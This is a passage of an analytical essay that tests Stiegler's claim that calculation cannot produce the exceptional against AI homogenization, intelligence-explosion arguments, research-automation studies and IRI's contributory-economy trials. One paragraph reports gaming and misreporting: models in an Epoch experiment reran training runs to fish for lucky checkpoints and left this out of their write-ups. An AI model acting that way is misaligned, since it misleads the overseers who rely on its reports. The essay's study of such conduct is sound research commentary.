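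Companies that tune models for approval also miss how alike the answers are, because a rater sees one or two answers at a time and can't tell that a million other people received the same one. Even a perfectly accurate measure of satisfaction would miss the loss that Stiegler describes, in which a sentence no longer shows who wrote it. To address it, someone has to compare answers across users and make variety a goal of the tuning.

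The number of independent systems also matters. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* cites a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that many decision-makers can do worse collectively by adopting one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each of them. Suppose ten journals each have an editor who wrongly rejects an important but unusual paper 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject it about 6 times in a million. If they all switch to one program that wrongly rejects such papers only 20% of the time, each journal makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that all ten reject the paper rises to 20%.

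By the same arithmetic, if twenty towns each started with one sentence containing the vanishing phrase and trained their own models separately, there would be a 97% chance that at least one town still had the phrase after ten rounds, against 16% for a single shared model. This is a good argument for locality in Stiegler's sense, but it works only if the models are separate. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that buying from ten companies doesn't provide ten independent sources.

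Alombert's conclusion fits this evidence better than her claim that probabilistic programs eliminate everything singular. She says that uniformity isn't intrinsic to digital writing and blames the business models of a few dominant companies. Companies could make variety the default, and people can also change when they use AI in their work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenization as a question of where the human contribution comes in a chain of writing steps. Wan and Kalman describe an earlier experiment in which similarity between advertisements rose by 60% when people had AI write them, and by 32% when people used it to review what they had written themselves.

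## Does the argument tell against self-improving AI?

An AI system that could do AI research might help build a better system, which could do the research better still, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and leading AI companies say they are building the automated researchers it would need. Stiegler's argument implies that the process should stall. On his view, adding computing power cannot scale up thinking, and the research will eventually need a new idea.

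### The case for an explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the opposing view in 1965. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" imagines a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

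Good's conclusion needs a further premise. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second manages an improvement of 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% better than the first. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers supplied the missing premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation can then improve on the last by 10%, and after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Chalmers allowed that returns might diminish or that people might decide not to build the machines, and when he wrote that human-level AI would come "before long", he meant within centuries.

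Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system improves is the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Beyond a certain point the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

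Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, argued from history instead. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars bought during the twentieth century. The curve rose exponentially even as the machines changed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one technology reached its limits, a new one took over. Kurzweil extended the curve and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

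### Kelly's disc

Stiegler's answer in the Shanghai lecture begins with Kevin Kelly's 2017 article against people he called "singularitans". Kelly accused them of treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with a mouse, an ordinary person, a genius and a superintelligence at successive points on one line. He named Bostrom's book as an example. Kelly preferred a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, which arranges species around the edge of a disc according to their DNA. Bacteria and cockroaches are as far from the centre as humans, because their ancestors have also reproduced successfully for three billion years. Kelly thought that minds also differ in many directions, and that engineers will invent kinds of thinking as different from ours as a propeller plane is from a bird.

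Stiegler accepts the disc but thinks Kelly has overlooked exosomatization, the making of organs outside the body. Kelly describes the aeroplane without recognizing it as an example. Once intelligence depends on artefacts, it can also become stupid. An animal can only fail, which in the end means dying, whereas people can destroy their own knowledge with the devices they build. Stiegler also objects that the skills on Kelly's list, such as deduction and spatial logic, are only functions, because a faculty needs a society that argues about what the functions are for. In his view, algorithms have produced a "hypertrophy of the understanding", an overgrowth of one function at the expense of the rest.

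Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but an explosion needs only one of them. A system could be useless at comforting a friend or running a school and still be good at designing its successor. Chalmers had already said that the argument works for any capacity that increases the ability to create systems with more of that capacity, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. It also requires that this capacity go along with others that people care about. Kelly's objection therefore concerns what an explosion would produce. If research skill turned out to be a narrow talent, the process might end in a superhuman AI researcher that was mediocre at everything else.

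Stiegler's correction faces a similar difficulty. An AI laboratory is a social arrangement with shared records, arguments and people who decide what the work is for. Stiegler says people have always brought new techniques into such arrangements, and adding AI agents to a laboratory is another case of this. An intelligence explosion could take place there without any machine thinking by itself. To rule this out, he would have to show that the people in the laboratory can't speed up and that the rest of the arrangement can't do without them.

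Kelly also objected to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. Nobody can work out how to cure a disease just by reading everything about it, because somebody also has to run experiments on cells and patients, and these take time. AI research is less exposed to this problem because its experiments run on computers, but the computers can run only so many at once. This limits how fast an intelligence explosion could happen, but it would slow down a laboratory full of Einsteins too, so it doesn't depend on anything being incalculable.

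### Moore's law as a programme

The last part of Kurzweil's curve is based on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Stiegler started his 2019 seminar in Nanjing from Moore's law, and in the third lecture he read it as a self-fulfilling programme. Chipmakers, their suppliers and software companies all planned on the next doubling, so they paid for the research that brought it about. This fits his wider thesis that capital "performatively realizes" its own way of knowing by building it into matter.

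The claim that Moore's law was self-fulfilling is largely correct as history. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what suppliers would have to deliver, and by which year. But the trend is real even if the industry worked to make it happen. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975. A program that needs those transistors runs just as well whatever led people to produce them.

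Wanting a trend to continue isn't enough to sustain it, either. Moore's law lasted because engineers kept finding ways to keep up with it. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. It had strong reasons to make that happen, but the chips got too hot, and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz.

Stiegler's reading is useful against anyone who treats Kurzweil's dates as fate, because it describes a programme that companies could abandon rather than a law of nature. He similarly accused Chris Anderson of mistaking a choice for something inevitable. This objection challenges the claim that an intelligence explosion is unavoidable, but leaves open whether one is possible.

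Doubling the density of a chip also came to require more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that it took more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI get harder to find at a similar rate, better machines may not be enough to sustain progress, let alone speed it up.

### When research feeds on itself

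Economists have a standard way to express this contest. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If a new method trains an equally good model at half the cost, A doubles. Let R be the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It would be 1 if twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, but it is usually less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy improvements run out.

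Now suppose that AI does the research and the number of chips stays the same. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next come faster. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows even though machines do all the work. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

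| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but after ten doublings the same chips would already do a thousand times as much. The formula also leaves out the cost of experiments, which might hold back even a very large number of AI researchers. It does show that an explosion depends on two measurable quantities, λ and β. Good assumed, in effect, that λ exceeds β, but neither he nor Stiegler had figures for them.

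In these terms, "thinking cannot be scaled" means that λ is zero for the part of research that needs a new direction, so a million agents would be no more likely to find it than one. This is partly right if the agents are copies of a single model, since they tend to have the same ideas, and duplicated ideas lower λ. But copies that draw their words at random don't all do the same thing. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the new direction, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. For λ to be zero, the chance on each attempt would have to be zero. That is the strong claim again, and the models' mathematical discoveries count heavily against it.

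### The last tenth

A more moderate version of Stiegler's claim is that people do some small but indispensable part of research that nobody can speed up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the arithmetic for such cases in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can't be made faster and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose researchers spend 10 days of a 100-day project choosing the question and judging ideas, and the other 90 writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. If agents do the 90 days of work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would make the project only 10 times as fast.

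A small bottleneck can prevent a runaway explosion but still allow a large speedup. Research that runs 9.2 times as fast gets through a decade's work in 13 months. Stiegler's emphasis on how rarely people think weakens his case further, because if the indispensable part took only 1 day in 100, the same agents would make the project about 50 times as fast.

Speed can also make up for poor judgement. Suppose only one question in ten is worth pursuing and the agents can't tell which. They could pursue all ten in 9 days of work, as long as there is some way to tell at the end which one succeeded. Whether this is practical depends on how much computing power the experiments need, since ten projects use roughly ten times as much as one.

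Stiegler's dictum thus becomes testable. It predicts that choosing questions and judging ideas will remain human work, and that this part of research won't shrink as models improve. Several studies from the second half of 2026 are relevant, though they divide research differently.

### What the companies delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes tasks that the company's researchers handed to agents. In October, without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) recounts. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months. Agents succeeded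 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models.

At a success rate of 46% per task, the agents would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row unaided about once in 2,400 tries. At 90%, they would succeed about one time in three. A failure that looks like a fundamental inability to do research can therefore disappear with a moderate improvement in reliability, and anyone trying to find a permanent limit has to allow for this.

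OpenAI's researchers used a median of $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and their agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The interviews are more relevant to Stiegler than these figures. Researchers criticized the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

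Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, weighted by how long the tasks would take people. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, and Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

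Amdahl's formula needs a share of time, but Anthropic counted decisions, which may differ enormously in importance. Its count therefore doesn't establish that the human share is already below a tenth. Deciding to train language models at all shaped more of the company's work than thousands of decisions about the next experiment. Anthropic also makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which is where Stiegler would expect to find thinking.

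The best outside evidence on the overall speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

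Readers can't check that last finding. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include analysis of bottlenecks.

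Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that λ exceeds β. When AI first joins in the research, R rises and the growth rate rises with it, but the growth rate could then level off. Evidence that progress feeds on itself would have to show the growth rate still rising after AI had taken over most of the work. The estimate does limit how much of the work can have stayed at its old speed. If AI alone accounts for 80% of the increase, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so that share can't be more than about 58%. Humans could still have been doing a tenth of the work, or even half, at the old speed.

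### Designing experiments

Researchers often use the word "taste" for their judgement of what is worth trying. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, the ability to choose a goal, from tactical taste, the ability to choose how to reach it. Strategic taste includes noticing that an odd result deserves attention, while tactical taste covers designing experiments and interpreting their results.

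*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful test of tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. Each person or model planned experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so a model couldn't win just by programming better. Work continued until it reached 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

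Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing power a researcher needed to reach a given score. By this measure, someone who matches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human level. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

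These results count against the view that planning experiments is the part of research calculation can't do. They also matter for the growth formula, because better taste gets more progress out of the same chips, so experiments limit progress less.

The study's second measure supports Stiegler's argument more. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked at the final scores instead of the computing needed to reach them, they found no sudden change, only a steady doubling in performance every 14.6 months. The models had become much quicker at reaching a given result, without a similar jump in how far they eventually got. This pattern fits Stiegler's remark that going faster round the circuit brings nobody closer to leaving it, although final performance was still improving substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so the study provides no evidence about the models' ability to choose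 them.

### Choosing the question and finding the idea

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Andy Hall and Andy Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Stiegler would predict this division, in which machines handle the means and people choose the ends. But the comparison is with one very good scholar, and most researchers wouldn't pick better questions than a leader in their field either, so the result doesn't show that the models can't think.

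Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents the central questions of two strong, unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A second model working with different software failed in the same ways.

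This is stronger evidence than a quiz about proposals, since the agents had to carry out their own ideas. But they were given the question, so they lacked something between the question and the engineering, such as knowing which approach to take or when to abandon one. The evidence also comes from only two papers, and the agents date from July 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested directly whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

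On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from known techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On this one problem, neither model's calculation produced the new idea.

Epoch's follow-up complicates any Stieglerian reading. It tested newer models that had evidently memorized the human paper, so they no longer needed to be original. They did better but still didn't match the published result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 began implementing it but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper didn't close the gap either. If the models had lacked only originality, supplying the idea should have been enough. Part of what they lacked was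 the persistence and skill to make a good idea work, and nobody has claimed that calculation can't produce those.

The models also misreported their work. Both reran nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Someone had to check everything by hand, which adds to the human share of the work. The misreporting also shows how a self-improving system could go wrong in a way that Stiegler would recognize. Without outside checks, each generation could build on its predecessor's inflated scores, so that scores kept rising without any improvement in the research.

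### Judging ideas

The agents that pursue ten questions at once need someone or something to judge between them before the experiments use up the budget. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research, which often concerns future systems and has no quick test. (*TASTE* is unrelated to *TasteVal*.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

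They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would average 46, and with so few pairs each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although both were excellent at practical tasks. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE". The other two models scored near chance.

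This result fits a fixed bottleneck better than any other in this group. Models improved quickly between August and November at nearly everything else, but not at all at this task. However, the sample is small, and limited effort may explain some of the result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions.

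A deeper problem is that agreement with experts is a poor test for the exceptional. Baig and colleagues had good reason to discard the pairs that divided their researchers, because those pairs would have had no right answer. But a proposal that changes a field is likely to divide people at first. The benchmark measures whether a model shares the settled judgement of competent specialists, so a model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. A low score for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore mean either that it was confused or that its judgement was ahead of the specialists', though confusion is much more likely.

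The researchers' estimated agreement rose from 53% before they discussed the proposals to 68% afterwards for the judgements they were confident of. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. The increase supports Stiegler's view that the faculties are social, but it doesn't show that only people benefit from discussion. Someone could have several models argue about a proposal before they score it, an idea also raised in the LessWrong discussion.

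### Telling the two kinds of bottleneck apart

Models do seem weakest at choosing research questions and judging ideas. That is not enough to support Stiegler's claim, because a real bottleneck can disappear within two years. Giving successive models the same test would show whether this one lasts. Suppose the share of research that needs a person is 10% now and halves with each new model. The greatest possible speed-up is then 10 times with this model, 20 with the next and 40 with the one after. If the share instead falls from 10% to 6% and stays there while everything else improves, the speed-up can never exceed about 17 times, and the remaining 6% would be worth studying philosophically.

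So far the evidence is mixed. Planning experiments looked like a human strength until recently, but by October 2026 the best model had overtaken the experts. The share of long tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided nearly tripled in seven months. Models' ability to judge proposals hasn't changed, but that comparison covers only three months. A fixed limit would also have to hold when companies change how they train their models. Most training rewards answers that a program or a rater can check quickly, so it may have given models little practice at judging ideas whose worth becomes clear only after years.

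Forecasters disagree about how soon the remaining human share of the work will disappear. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks resemble the ones Claude has already taken over, but the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest. Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

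Neither forecast supports the claim that full automation is impossible in principle, since Erdil also expects it but disagrees about when. Recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

If people must supply some of the judgement for years to come, it will matter how many people have good judgement. OpenAI asked 101 people at the company how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the most advanced agents, and the median answer was 40%. That may be a sensible trade for one team over three months, but a company that stopped hiring beginners could run short of people with good judgement before it had a model that could replace them. Researchers learn which questions are worth asking partly by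 spending years on the routine work that agents now do.

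## What use of calculation did Stiegler propose?

Stiegler wanted to give calculation a different function, which he called refunctionalization. He didn't reject or condemn calculation. On pages 279 and 280 of the *Nanjing Lectures*, he uses the same word, following Freud, for the way education and artefacts give the organs of the body new functions. For example, years of practice give a hand a function on the saxophone that it doesn't have naturally.

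In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler says the new function of artificial intelligence should be to "minimize entropy and increase negentropy and anti-entropy". This is compatible with the strong claim if calculation does the preparation and people make the change. Alombert quotes a similar passage from *Bifurcate*, in which algorithms serve the mental and collective functions that escape calculation. For instance, a program could find every recorded solo that borrows a phrase from an earlier one, and Nora could then decide which habit to break.

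This division of labour could make sense even if the strong claim is false and a calculation can sometimes make the turn itself. Leaving turns to people would then be a choice, and it would have to be justified by the social claim that people who stop making turns lose the ability to make them.

### Time for work

Stiegler called his general aim dis-automatization. An automatism is anything a person or machine does without having to think about it. Stiegler believed that free action builds on automatisms. The Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which he founded at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, has tried to put the idea into practice. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* (2025) gives the example of an actor who memorizes a part in order to improvise beyond it. A society dis-automatizes when it uses the time its machines save to question its routines and change them.

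In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, Stiegler (2018) argued that wages would soon stop distributing the gains from automation. In the model he associated with Keynes, companies that produced more also paid more, and employees spent their wages on the products. Robots earn no wages, so somebody else has to be able to buy what they make. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017/2018* (2019) cites a forecast by the consultancy Roland Berger that three million jobs would disappear within ten years. Nothing like this has happened so far in France, where more people had jobs in 2024 than in 2014. But the proposal doesn't depend on the forecast, because machines can save time without abolishing jobs, and a society still has to decide who gets that time.

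Stiegler wanted people to spend the time saved by automation on work, which he distinguished from employment. In employment, as IRI describes it, people carry out tasks that they didn't help define and can't change. Work develops knowledge, whether of physics, cooking or bringing up a child. IRI calls developing such abilities "capacitation". The idea draws on the economist Amartya Sen's notion of capabilities, the real possibilities people have to choose how they live.

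A "contributory income" would pay people for the time they spend on capacitation. The model is the French unemployment insurance scheme for performing artists and stage technicians. A musician who works 507 hours within twelve months receives benefits between engagements, and can use that time to practise and rehearse. Stiegler wanted to extend something like this to everyone. Unlike a universal basic income, the contributory income would have a condition for renewal. People would have to take temporary jobs that used what they had learned, with employers that had earned a "contributory" label. If Nora spent a year studying the music of her town, she might then have to teach it for a few months at a local school.

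### Records that keep disagreements

Stiegler opposed economic calculation that influences behaviour by circulating averages, as Bishop notes, and he wanted data structures with room for interpretation and debate. Suppose five people give an album five stars and five others give it one star. The average is three, the same as for an album that all ten gave three stars. The kind of system Stiegler wanted would also store who disagreed and why.

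IRI describes a social network based on a proposal by Harry Halpin and Yuk Hui. It starts with groups that share a project, whereas Facebook starts with individuals and links them to each other. Members annotate texts or recordings, and algorithms compare the annotations to find where interpretations converge or diverge. The program can then suggest that certain people form a group or hold a debate. The group can also revise its annotation categories, so the program doesn't fix in advance what people may disagree about.

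The passage in *Bifurcate* also proposes "incalculable" fields in the data. This makes more sense as a rule about authority than as a claim that no program can process those fields, since a language model can now read a thousand comments and sort them by argument. Under such a rule, a program may sort the comments, but people settle the debate. This reading fits the distinction Stiegler drew against Rouvroy between digitizing something and reducing it to calculation.

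In the text published by Biennale Warszawa, Stiegler went further and called for a new foundation for theoretical computer science. These proposals don't require one, because existing databases can store annotations and Turing's theory already covers any program that compares them. IRI asks more modestly for algorithms that take account of meaning and rely on more than information theory. Engineers can pursue that goal with existing computer science.

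### The trial in Seine-Saint-Denis

On 5 May 2016, three French ministers asked Patrick Braouezec, the president of Plaine Commune, to set up a trial of these ideas with IRI (IRI, 2017). Plaine Commune is a group of nine towns in Seine-Saint-Denis, just north of Paris. One of the ministers was Emmanuel Macron, who became president of France a year later. That September, Stiegler and Braouezec presented the plan, based on open source and contributory income, at a festival run by the communist newspaper *L'Humanité* (Ferreira, 2016, *For a "disruption, European style"*).

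The trial was officially called a "contributory learning territory". Stiegler told Solidarum, a French publication on social projects, that he couldn't say precisely or definitively what this was, and that he was trying to build one with researchers, local organizations and above all residents. The lack of a clear definition makes the trial's success hard to judge.

Researchers spent 2017 surveying the area, including people who cooked or repaired cars in the street. IRI then developed workshops, the best documented of which deal with small children and screens. The first began in 2017 at a mother-and-child health centre in Saint-Denis, where parents and staff met researchers led by the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière and the biologist Maël Montévil. From 2022 to 2025, a larger programme took 89 people, 34 of them parents, through cycles of nine sessions. At the start, 65% of the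 health professionals and 80% of the families said they didn't know enough to deal with the subject. By the end, 90% of all participants said they knew enough, and many reported less screen time.

These figures are IRI's own and rely on participants' accounts of themselves. People who have just attended nine sessions of a course have some reason to say that it worked. Some of the parents founded an association in 2024 to continue the workshops. This is better evidence, because they are now passing on what they learned, which is what Stiegler meant by knowledge. General practitioners and the hospital in Saint-Denis are planning a more demanding test, with 290 families, of whether a short version of the programme reduces screen use by children under three.

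Other workshops use computers to prepare a decision that people then make. Pupils redesign part of their neighbourhood in Luanti, a free video game engine similar to Minecraft. The organizers made a set of cards about imaginary cities to keep the designs from all looking the same. In the next step of the method, residents, architects and officials discuss the designs, and a smaller group chooses ideas that could go into the real project.

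The economic side of the trial was much smaller. A local currency, the eco, attracted 650 residents and 105 businesses and other professional members. They made about 50 transactions a week, averaging 10.75 ecos each, or less than one eco per member per week. Residents could earn 10 ecos for having an appliance repaired, 7 for helping to collect litter, and 5 for joining a series of neighbourhood cooking sessions. From January 2024, a total of 128 people attended 22 of these sessions and cooked nearly 1,000 portions, which cost between 0.70 and 2 euros each. The funding, which was linked to the 2024 Olympics, then ran out. The association that managed the currency went into liquidation on 18 December 2025.

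In Seine-Saint-Denis, Stiegler's followers have tried out workshops and small rewards, but not the main economic idea, the contributory income, which IRI still describes as a mechanism for the future. IRI concludes that such a project needs lasting funding and should spend less on the currency. It also thinks that under current law, participants would have to be paid through employment contracts, which is awkward for a scheme meant to free work from employment.

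### Wikipedia, Tournesol and a talking machine

In a talk at the Collège de France, Alombert called for "hermeneutic and deliberative digital technologies", meaning ones that help people interpret and debate. Her article on collective intelligence gives two existing examples.

The first is Wikipedia, whose contributors debate articles under public rules. It keeps each article's earlier versions and a page of arguments about it, so it already has much of the data structure that Stiegler wanted. But its rules exclude original research and require that each view get space in proportion to its support in published sources. Under these rules, an editor would have been right to delete Mendel's results before he published them. Wikipedia can therefore give people the knowledge they need for a new idea, but it is a poor place to introduce one.

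Alombert's second example is Tournesol, a platform that recommends videos. Volunteers judge videos by criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the topic, and an algorithm uses their judgements to decide what to recommend. She contrasts this with recommendations based on averages of what people watch most. Tournesol is no less statistical, since it also has to turn many judgements into a ranking, but it counts considered opinions instead of clicks. This gives it the independent estimate of quality that Nora's streaming service lacks. A good video that hardly anyone has seen can rank high, though one that divides the volunteers may still rank below one that everybody finds fairly good.

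IRI now also applies the contributory economy to AI companies. It cites Shumailov's study of model collapse to argue that language models need human contributions, and suggests that companies pay for them through taxes or agreements with groups of contributors. Fairness is a better reason to pay than model collapse, which developers can largely prevent. Companies profit from the work of artists and Wikipedia volunteers, whether or not their models would collapse without new contributions.

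In *Dis-automation*, Crogan (2022) looks at artists who work with automation. Ron Herrema composes with software that generates variations on a melody, and wants to understand how handing over control to an algorithm can make music more personal. Rachel Smith showed people how to install and experiment with a face recognition program. For another project, Smith inserted pictures into the successive stages of a neural network tasked with recognizing a cat, and let the strange intermediate images influence new paintings. In *I am Echoborg*, by Rik Lander and Phil D. Hall, audience members discuss the future of humans and AI with a chatbot. An actress speaks the chatbot's lines while a screen shows the program at work, including its mistakes.

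These projects show that people can use automation to examine automation. Crogan's evidence comes mainly from interviews with the artists and from watching audiences at a show he helped develop, so it is little guide to how many other people would do the same. He doesn't think artists and philosophers can change the general direction by themselves, and says governments and large companies would have to act too. He also cites Ross's observation that Stiegler struggled to turn his local projects into recommendations for the whole world.

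Smith's paintings also make it hard to separate preparing for a new step from taking it. Smith describes the process as a dialogue with the network. Crogan thinks Stiegler would have called it a monologue, because the tools people think with are part of them. But if the network is part of the artist, and one of its images suggested the new step, then the step came from a calculation within the artist. Stiegler can use this argument to keep the human as the author only by weakening his strong claim that calculation cannot produce the exceptional.

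### How could anyone measure it?

On page 11 of the lectures, Stiegler describes an economy in which "the primordial value is negentropy", meaning a growing diversity of species and of knowledge. Two pages later, he says that the object of desire exceeds all calculation. Yet an economy has to determine whom to pay and how much. Neither thermodynamic entropy nor the mutual information between towns and dishes can determine the amount.

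At first, IRI planned to develop quantifiable indicators of "negentropic impact", such as effects on biodiversity, education or common well-being. It took encouragement from Sen, who helped to create the Human Development Index and pointed out that men in Harlem were less likely to reach forty than men in Bangladesh, despite having higher average incomes. His comparison shows that a well-chosen indicator can measure differences that income figures miss. But when money depends on a number, people learn to raise the number, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

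The eco rewards had another problem, more specific to Stiegler's aims. The organizers had to decide in advance which acts to reward, so they could reward only behaviour they already expected, and nobody can anticipate a bifurcation.

The best answer in these texts has two parts, one of which is deliberation. IRI (2020) sets out a procedure in which people in the workshops help to develop the criteria and indicators for the value of knowledge before anyone awards a label or translates the results into accounts. In the 2025 version, a local body debates the indicators. People decide what counts before anything is calculated, and they can change the criteria if something turns up that the criteria don't cover.

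The other part is the contributory income itself, because it pays for time. The French scheme counts a musician's hours, regardless of how good the concerts were. Mendel's abbey housed and fed him while he grew his peas, without having to price what he might discover. An economy can therefore pay for the conditions in which new knowledge arises without measuring the knowledge itself. This removes most of the contradiction, but it also gives up defining value by the increase of negentropy, since nobody would be measuring the increase.

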